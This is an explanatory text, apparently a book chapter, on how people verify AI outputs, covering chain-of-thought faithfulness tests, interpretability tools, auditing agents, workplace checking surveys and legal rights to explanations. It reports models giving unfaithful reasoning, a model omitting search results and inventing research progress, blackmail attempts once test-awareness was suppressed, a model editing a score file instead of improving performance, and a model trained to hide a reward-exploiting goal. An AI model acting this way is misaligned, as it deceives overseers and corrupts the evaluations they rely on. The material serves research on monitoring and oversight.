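To test a diagnosis, the engineer can change one step and run the rest again several times, because the model chooses its words partly at random and a single rerun proves little. Suppose the original prompt gives the wrong answer in 14 of 20 runs, and a prompt that puts the pay rule in a separate sentence gives it in none of 20. The wording clearly mattered, but by the calculation used earlier for clean tests, 20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, so the engineer should do more runs before calling the problem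 fixed.

A trace can prove that a passage reached the model, but not that the model used it. It also can't show how a correct passage led to a wrong answer, because everything that happened inside the model is recorded as a single row of the table.

### The reasoning a model writes out

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The leave assistant might write, "The passage grants sixteen weeks on full pay, so she can take sixteen weeks." An engineer who compared this with the passage would see the misreading. But the model generates these steps too, and they explain the answer only if they accurately describe the process that produced it.

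Researchers often test this by inserting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random.
3. Ask again with a hint in front of the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
4. If the model switches to B, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

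The usual score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If a model switches on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, it scores 25 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an Anthropic study from 2025 that found scores as low as 25 per cent for some kinds of hint. The study tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers train such models to write long chains of thought.

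Some switches happen by chance, which makes the score too low. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and would change 90 of its answers if asked again without a hint. About a third of those changes, or 30, would land on the hinted option by chance. If the model switched to the hinted option 200 times in all, the hint probably caused only 170 of them. Even perfectly faithful reasoning would then score 85 per cent.

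More fundamentally, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might lead the model to consider option B, but the facts the model then writes down might decide the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete because it omits why the model considered B, but it would not be false. The paper also points out that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, so searching for mentions of the hint can mislead in either direction. Its experiments used three fairly small models, with three to eight billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the large reasoning models that companies now use.

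The result also depends on which text the testers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. Outsiders can see only a summary of many newer models' thinking, so tests on those models partly measure how good the summary is.

Researchers can also change a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut short Claude models' reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake inserted in the middle of its calculation, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The experiments showed that the faithfulness of a model's reasoning depends on the task and the form of the reasoning as well as on the model. Other researchers have used measurements inside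 models to show that some settle on an answer early and go on writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, did substantially better than models without reasoning training. The comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which suggested that the user favoured an answer.

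Developers are often more interested in *monitorability*, which is whether someone reading a model's reasoning could notice what they need to know. A model can write nothing false and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

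An engineer can use a model's written reasoning to decide what to test. If the leave assistant writes that the passage grants full pay throughout, the engineer can change the number of full-pay weeks in the passage and see whether the reasoning and the answer change too. Written reasoning doesn't help with steps that the model didn't write down.

### Following one answer through a model

Each layer of a language model turns the text into new lists of numbers, called *activations*. These numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually has several unrelated roles. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations in terms of *features*, patterns that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

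Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. In their first example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. They investigated in five steps:

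1. They trained a more readable replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. Wherever the replacement differed from the original, they added a correction that nobody can interpret.
3. They calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the final answer. The result is an *attribution graph*.
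4. They removed the weak connections, looked at other texts in which each remaining feature was active, and grouped features with similar meanings.
5. They changed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

An attribution graph resembles a SHAP explanation, except that it shows the contributions of steps inside the model as well as parts of the input. If the "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, "Texas" contributes 2 to "say Austin". These contributions add up only because the researchers copy *attention* from the original model and hold it fixed. Attention controls which earlier words the model draws on at each point.

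In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" activated "Texas". "Texas" and "capital" then led to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model worked out the answer in two steps and used a shortcut as well.

The graph describes the replacement, so the evidence about Claude itself comes from the fifth step. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

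The last result is strong evidence, because a memorized sentence about Dallas would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they saw the effects. They warn that their method of changing features guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features in the earlier layers, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

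The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tested. The published examples come from these successes, and even they describe only a small part of what the model did. The graphs don't show why the model attended to one word and not another, or why a feature that should have been active wasn't. When the method works on a prompt, an experienced user can find the main mechanism in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours. That is fast for research but too slow for checking an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day.

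### Reasoning that starts from the hint

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to check written reasoning. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do directly, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and arrived at 4.

According to the graph, the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, 4. Features for that answer and for the coming multiplication by 5 had led to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the model's written reasoning ended at that answer. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can find, it always got the right result, whatever answer they suggested.

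Output checking could easily have missed this. In radians, the cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks correct to one decimal place. A reader who checked that line with a calculator might have concluded that the model had done the calculation.

The researchers call the example somewhat artificial. They suspected the answer before they looked, and an auditor usually wouldn't. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the hint.

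### Words the model hasn't written

In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler way to read some of what a model has worked out but not written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which translates the activations at a given layer into a ranked list of words. The researchers first measure how small changes to the activations at that layer affect the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. To read an activation h, they calculate

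softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for each token the model can write, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the largest shares are the ones that an activation like h tends to make the model write at some point, averaged over many contexts.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether "spider" affects the answer, the researchers swap it for "ant" in the model's activations. If an activation measured 5 in the direction for "spider" and 1 in the direction for "ant", the swap would change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answers 6 instead of 8.

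Across 50 questions of this kind, involving animals, countries and so on, a swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers think some swaps failed because the lens has directions only for single tokens, and the model may represent a concept in some other way.

A swap could also succeed because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer, 8. In that case, the researchers would have changed the answer directly and learned nothing about an intermediate step. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer.

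They also checked whether the lens finds the part of an activation that matters. They used another method to build a representation of each intermediate concept, then split each representation into the part that a few of the lens's directions could express and the remainder. The first part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variation. They then repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

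| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part the lens can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the part the lens can express held fixed | 6% |

Changing the small part of the activation affected the answer much more than changing the other parts did. This comparison makes the explanation more convincing than a single successful swap would.

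A word on the list may play no role in a particular task. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the name of the language for another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list in both tasks, so reading the list alone would not have shown that only the first answer depended on it.

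Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a similarly selective effect from removing the words that ranked highest. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. The lens is therefore best suited to explaining answers that need intermediate steps. Even for those, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connected the words, and some lists make no sense to a human reader.

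### Auditing agents and system cards

Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses both internal measurements and automated tests, which it describes in published reports called *system cards*. Language models called *auditing agents* do much of the testing. They send the tested model messages, invent situations and imitate the tools it tries to use. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, further investigations that agents carried out on their own, and external comparisons using Petri, an open-source auditing tool.

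In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the automated audit, where *aligned* means behaving as the developer intends. The audit tested the model's behaviour in situations the agents invented, but it didn't explain that behaviour. If language models also score the transcripts, they may make the same mistakes as one another, as the judges in An and colleagues' test did.

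Internal measurements can help explain what an auditing agent finds. In one audit, an agent invited Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent research on understanding AI models. The agent returned fake search results, including a claim that Anthropic had closed its team working on the subject. The model left these claims out of its reply and described made-up research progress instead. From the transcript alone, the model seemed to be hiding bad news about Anthropic.

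The Jacobian lens, applied to the invented results, showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the model left the results out because it recognized them as an attempt to manipulate it. This is plausible, but the words show only that the concepts were present. A better test would be to suppress those concepts and see whether the model then reported the search results. Recognizing a fake also doesn't explain why the model invented research progress.

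Researchers ran a similar experiment to find out whether a model behaves well partly because the situation looks like a test. In an invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the emails, so the researchers suppressed these and related words and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent.

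In the other 167 runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on signs of a test. But the 180 clean runs were weaker evidence about real use than they seemed, because the concept "fake" was active in the model during them. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports automated audits in which it suppressed representations of this kind. The card also covers "model diffing", which compares the internals of different versions of a model.

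Sometimes the internal evidence adds little to what the trace shows. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, but anyone reading the trace could have seen the edit. The lens might help show whether the model was cheating or had misunderstood the task, but people would still have to decide what "manipulation" means in that context.

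Other tools break a model's activations into features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to do this for the activations at one layer. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". People or other models assign these labels after looking at examples, so a label can be wrong, and a label alone does not prove anything about the model's motives.

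Researchers can test such tools most fairly on a model in which they have planted a fault, because they then know the right explanation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers, and to keep this goal secret. One feature connected with those biases was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation, but in only one of them without that formatting. One bias was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem. When the researchers suppressed the features connected with the biases, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

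The same model also showed that a plausible explanation can be incomplete. It recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, another of the biases. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the influence came from other features to do with recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an auditor who had tried only that might have concluded that they were the main cause.

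Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than finding something. Lindsey and colleagues say that, if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only a very modest reason to think the model safe, because the method has a significant chance of missing a problem. The paper on the Jacobian lens likewise doesn't claim that the lens would reveal all harmful reasoning.

Outsiders can check these methods more easily than the results. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But the weights of Claude models are not public, so an outsider who doubts an explanation in a system card can't suppress the feature and see what happens. The company with the leave assistant has the same limit if it rents its model from a supplier. It can change the passage, the prompt or the question and rerun the assistant,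 but it can't change anything inside the model.

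## How much AI output people check at work

Surveys and interviews since late 2024 suggest that many people who use AI at work check some outputs and accept others unchecked. People mostly check an output by reading it, running it or looking something up. Few trace an answer through the software or study a model's activations.

### The loop, the tax and the debt

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for writing software by talking to a model. He describes such work as a loop in which the AI generates something and a person verifies it. *Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loop among people who make charts. They type an instruction, the model writes code, and they look at the result and type another instruction, so a faster model shortens only the step where the model writes code.

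The "verification tax" is the time spent checking AI output, which reduces the time AI saves. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to write a report without AI. With AI she spends 10 minutes on prompts, 50 on checking and 20 on repairs, so she saves 40 minutes. If checking took 100 minutes, she would lose 10. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* that the tool saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing together take less time than the old method. One student they interviewed stopped asking models for research papers because sifting out the invented ones would take at least as long as finding real ones.

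"Verification debt" is the backlog of unchecked work that builds up when people save time by not checking AI output. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* traces the phrase to Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who used it at a company conference in December 2025. The comparison with debt fits because a postponed check can take more work. A programmer might need ten minutes to read a new function today. If colleagues build on it for six months before anyone notices a fault, somebody has to understand the function and everything that depends on it. Unlike a loan, though, unchecked work creates no extra work later if it happens to be right.

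All three phrases refer to checking outputs, which is only one of the four uses of "verification" described earlier. The people checking the outputs don't have to find out why the model produced them.

### Sonar's survey of developers

The most quoted figures on checking come from Sonar, which surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report. Ninety-six per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, and 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Thirty-eight per cent said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. The developers estimated that AI wrote or helped to write 42 per cent of the code they committed.

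Sonar sells SonarQube, a program that checks code, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. In its summary of the survey, Sonar doesn't explain how it chose the developers. It claims that SonarQube users are 44 per cent less likely to have outages caused by AI code, but companies that buy checking tools may be more careful in other ways too, so this doesn't show that SonarQube caused the difference.

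Not fully trusting code is also different from believing it is wrong. A developer who expects 99 of every 100 AI-written functions to work doesn't fully trust them, but has good reason to keep using them. ITPro overstated the survey's findings when it reported that most developers "don't trust the output". The 52 per cent who don't always check AI code include anyone who checks nine changes out of ten, so they don't support the headline's claim that nearly half don't check it. The 38 per cent had only compared the effort of two kinds of review, but the headline presented the extra effort as their reason for not checking.

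For the same reason, the 48 per cent figure doesn't show how much AI code goes unchecked. It counts developers, and those who check least may write the most code or the least. Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. In an earlier survey by the software company Cloudsmith, which ITPro also mentions, 67 per cent said they actively review code before deploying it. That is a less strict standard than "always", and a team can review a change after committing it but before customers use it.

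ITPro reports that 61 per cent of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. A quick read is least likely to catch that kind of error.

### Who checks, and how

Smaller studies have asked more detailed questions about other kinds of work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses an online survey with mostly open-ended questions. *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with academics about literature reviews. Three more teams interviewed students, chart makers and people who build products on language models.

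| Study | People | Data collected | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | December 2024 to January 2025 | Online survey |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | 19 people who build language-model products | February to May 2025 | Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes |
| Viana and colleagues | 36 graduate student workers at a US university | May to September 2025 | One-hour interviews |
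| Spivak and colleagues | 18 data-visualisation practitioners in 8 countries | September to October 2025 | Interviews averaging 28 minutes |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 8 researchers, half of them in computer science | Published in 2025 | Interviews of about 40 minutes |

In the online survey, 38 per cent of users said they always verify ChatGPT's output, 51 per cent said they do so selectively and 11 per cent said they never do. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for other users. They also showed participants an example of a hallucination, which immediately reduced some people's trust and may have made others more inclined to say that they check. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting summaries without question.

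Ryser and colleagues cite a much worse figure from a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66 per cent of employees rely on AI output without verifying it. The two results may be closer than they look, because people who check selectively also rely on some unchecked answers. Together with those who never check, they make up 62 per cent of the ChatGPT users.

A quarter of the users said they decide whether to check an answer by considering what would happen if it were wrong. One user listed three things that make checking more likely: serious consequences, a subject they can't judge from their own knowledge, and an answer that seems illogical. The first two are good reasons to check, but someone relying on the third would miss errors that seem plausible.

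In the interviews, 8 of the 18 chart makers mentioned looking for something visibly wrong, which was the most common method in that group. Twelve of the 19 product builders relied on informal "vibe checks" of their systems' outputs. One, who was building a writing assistant, read lines of dialogue aloud, judged whether they sounded like the character, and scored them out of ten in a spreadsheet. A glance is enough to notice a state missing from a map. It is much less useful for finding code that runs but groups the data wrongly, which one chart maker called the most common problem.

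Comparing the output with a source is more reliable. Of the 36 student workers, 31 checked answers outside the model. The academics searched for the titles of suggested papers in Google Scholar, looked up their identifiers, or opened the papers themselves. Only opening a paper can show whether it supports the claim. Among the chart makers, five checked a few data points, five compared figures such as the minimum and maximum with the original data, and three made a fuller comparison with the raw data.

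Four chart makers ran the code the model had written, and two asked for several kinds of chart for the same task. Most of the student workers (32 of 36) reworded their prompts when an answer disappointed them. Rewording can improve an answer, but a better-looking answer may still be wrong.

Some people ask a model to do the checking. Twelve student workers compared answers from several models. Three chart makers had the same model or another one check the work or run tests, and three product builders used language models as judges. The 12 students included seven of the 15 who spoke English as a foreign language. These numbers are too small to show that language made the difference, but people who find the sources harder to read may have more reason to consult a second model.

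Fifteen of the product builders also worked with specialists, such as lawyers who checked whether legal answers were accurate. Seventeen collected feedback from users, often as a thumbs up or down, but one pointed out that a legal answer can be wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs down doesn't show which. Teams may not know how to act on even a precise score. Another participant asked colleagues what they would do if groundedness fell to 0.5 and whether they would withdraw the product, but got no answer.

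People can also lose the expertise they need to check AI output. One doctoral student had let ChatGPT write so much statistical code that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. Later, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because ChatGPT had added a function that generated the expected result and the student had accepted the code without noticing.

Hardly anyone used the model's explanations to check its output. Only one of the 18 chart makers asked it to explain a result for this purpose. Viana and colleagues counted 14 ways students dealt with the risks of AI, and asking for an explanation wasn't one of them. When Ryser and colleagues asked how to reduce hallucinations, a fifth of users wanted the model to cite its sources, and some wanted to see its reasoning.

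The academics also had no lasting record of which outputs they had verified or how. When they asked a model to polish a paragraph, it sometimes moved a citation to a different claim, so a reference that had been checked could end up attached to an unverified sentence.

All these figures are self-reported, and the interviews ended in October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so people may now check less, or may give AI harder work that needs more checking.

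### The argument that checking can't keep up

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), argue that human checking will limit what the economy gains from AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow.
2. The cost of verifying the result can't fall as fast, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long they must wait to see how things turn out.
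3. AI systems will therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to verify.
4. Companies will use this work anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.
5. Having AI verify AI doesn't solve the problem, because the two systems share blind spots.

Suppose a memo takes four hours to write and one to check. In a 40-hour week, one person can write and check eight. If AI reduces the writing time to nothing, the same person can check 40, and better AI won't raise that number unless checking gets faster. If the AI writes 100 memos a week, the person can leave 60 unread or spend 24 minutes on each.

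Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose outputs people can check in seconds. They expect trouble with tasks that are easy to automate but hard to check, a category they call the "runaway risk zone". For example, a model can score an applicant for a five-year loan instantly, but the bank waits years to learn whether the borrower repays.

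Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to check AI output. Experts learn by doing routine work, so a company that gives this work to AI trains fewer of them. They cite evidence that employment has fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. People who keep their jobs can also lose skills, as the student who forgot how to set up a table shows.

The fourth step depends on who pays for mistakes. A bank that lends using bad scores loses its own money, so it has a reason to check them, while a supplier that sells the scores may lose nothing. Catalini and colleagues accept that rules can change this and want the law to make companies liable for more of the harm their systems cause.

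### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare chance to test the argument on records instead of recollections. It covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

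| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects. The company put no limit on how much AI its developers could use, so most companies would probably gain less.

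Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Developers were also giving the tool far more of their work, so a given task may still have become cheaper. But cheaper automation doesn't necessarily reduce a company's total bill.

The evidence for the second and third steps is strong. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

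If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, people reviewed more pull requests in total than before. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, people reviewed 89 and commented on 39. It later handled 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and commented on 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing submitted 67.5 per cent of these, and they got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

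The harm that Catalini et al. predict is harder to find. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

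The merge rate and the rate of reverted changes don't rule out slower damage. More lenient reviewing keeps the merge rate high regardless of quality. The rate of reverted changes doesn't count unnoticed faults or code that works but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8), and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

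Catalini and colleagues could reply that ordinary measures wouldn't show the damage they have in mind because it is hidden. That may be so, but the theory still needs a test that could show it is wrong. For example, experts could carefully review a random sample of merged changes, without knowing which ones a person had already reviewed, and count the faults in each group.

### Whether software can do the checking

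Companies can automate checking too, which is an obvious objection to Catalini and colleagues' theory. This company did so, and AI review overtook human review soon after the target was set, with no clear loss of quality so far. But according to the theory's fifth step, such checks give false confidence, and the AI judges described earlier tended to miss the same errors.

However, the fifth step applies only when the checker resembles the system it checks. Type checkers and tests don't, and they cost almost nothing to run on every change. People can write a test once and use it thousands of times, so checking can get much cheaper for work with clear requirements, such as code that calculates interest. For work that depends on judgement, a company still has to choose between people and AI judges.

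Companies can also save human time by checking only a random sample of outputs. As with the leave assistant, if reviewers check 300 outputs and find no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1 per cent. This takes the same number of hours whether the company produces 30,000 outputs a month or 300,000, so sampling stays practical as AI output grows. But sampling only estimates the error rate, so with 300,000 outputs and a rate just under 1 per cent, nearly 3,000 wrong ones would still reach the people who rely on them.

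## Outside audits and legal duties to explain decisions

A company can decide how much of its AI output to check, and it holds the model, the data and the records. A person turned down by its system therefore usually can't check the decision herself. She has to rely on what the law entitles her to see, or on an *audit*, in which people examine a system or its decisions against stated criteria and report what they find.

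### What an outsider needs

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which set out the facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). When the customer asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

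A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose at least the customer's data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the customer to get a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The list matters because a company can easily invent a formula that yields one known score, but would find it much harder to invent one that also reproduces hundreds of other people's scores.

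The questions an auditor can answer depend on how much access she has. If she can only send applications to a bank's model and read the scores, she can test whether changing the neighbourhood changes a score. She needs the stored application and the version of the model that scored it to reconstruct a past decision. She needs the code to find a hidden program that treats test cases differently from real ones. She also has to establish that the model she is testing is the one the bank uses, because the bank controls the system (Trager's harder kind of verification).

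An auditor's independence affects the evidence even when everyone is honest about the model. Suppose 400 of a bank's 10,000 loan files contain a serious error. If the auditor picks 75 files at random, she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, since 0.96^75 is about 0.05. If the bank picks the files, she may find none. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may also hesitate to report errors.

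Another auditor should be able to repeat the work and get the same result. For a loan model, this means keeping the model, the input and the code. Repeating the work is harder with the leave assistant, which may word its answer differently each time and may run on a rented model that the supplier later withdraws.

### An audit of one refused loan

Take the applicant who scored 0.80 at the bank that refuses anyone above 0.60. Her file shows a low income and five late payments, and the bank's rules forbid it to use her neighbourhood. An audit of her refusal might go like this:

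1. The auditor asks for the application, the data the model received, the score, the stored model, the code that applies the cut-off, the lending policy and any notes by staff.
2. She runs the stored model on the stored data and gets 0.80. She also reruns several hundred other applications, chosen at random, and gets the scores that the bank recorded at the time.
3. She changes the neighbourhood in the application, and the score stays the same. She then compares real applicants with similar finances from different neighbourhoods and finds no difference.
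4. She checks the late payments with the lenders who reported them. Four of the five belong to another customer with the same name.
5. She corrects the file and runs the model again. The score falls to 0.58.

She found that the bank had used its approved model, followed its rule about neighbourhoods and applied its cut-off correctly, but that the refusal was unjustified. Given the true facts, the bank's policy required it to accept the applicant.

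The bank could have answered her complaint with a report showing that the model ranks borrowers well and has similar error rates for men and women. Even if the report were accurate, it would not have revealed the mistake.

| Evidence | What it shows about her refusal | What it shows about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments checked with the lenders | Whether the bank relied on true facts | Very little, from one file |
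| Rerun of the stored model | Whether her score came from the approved model | Whether recorded scores can be reproduced, if the auditor reruns many |
| Lending policy and cut-off | Whether the bank followed its own rule | What the rule is |
| SHAP values for her application | Which recorded inputs raised her score, whether or not they were true | Very little |
| Accuracy on past loans | Nothing about the facts in her file | How well scores predict repayment on average |
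| Comparison of groups | Nothing about the facts in her file | Whether one group fares worse |

If all five late payments had been hers, the auditor would have found that the bank applied its rule correctly to accurate information. Judging whether the rule itself is reasonable requires evidence that people with high scores repay less often on average. But the bank has no repayment records for people it refused, so no audit can establish whether this applicant would have repaid.

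Some legally required audits cover only averages. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous paper submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, cites New York City's Local Law 144 as an example. Before using an automated hiring tool, an employer there must have a recent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates. The audit can reveal that the tool favours one group, but it doesn't give a rejected candidate a way to challenge her own result.

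### The GDPR and the Austrian ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to tell people about such decisions in advance, and Article 15 lets people ask about them afterwards. In both cases, the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the expected consequences. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 also gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their own view and to contest the result.

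The Vienna court asked what "meaningful information" includes. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company must provide it in a concise and intelligible form, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

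For credit scores, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The refused applicant would learn, for example, that the bank would have accepted her if she had no more than one late payment. Since her own records show only one, she would have grounds to contest the decision.

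The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. A clear and plausible account of a procedure the company did not use would not meet this requirement, which is why the contradictory score in the Austrian case mattered. The Court held that the company must also explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had given the customer. But the Court did not say how the customer could detect an unfaithful explanation. It did not adopt the expert's list or say that the company must give her enough material to test the explanation herself. Her right to check that her personal data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15.

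Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Like an auditor, the authority or court can therefore see evidence that the customer can't. The Court also held that EU law does not allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

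### Article 86 of the AI Act

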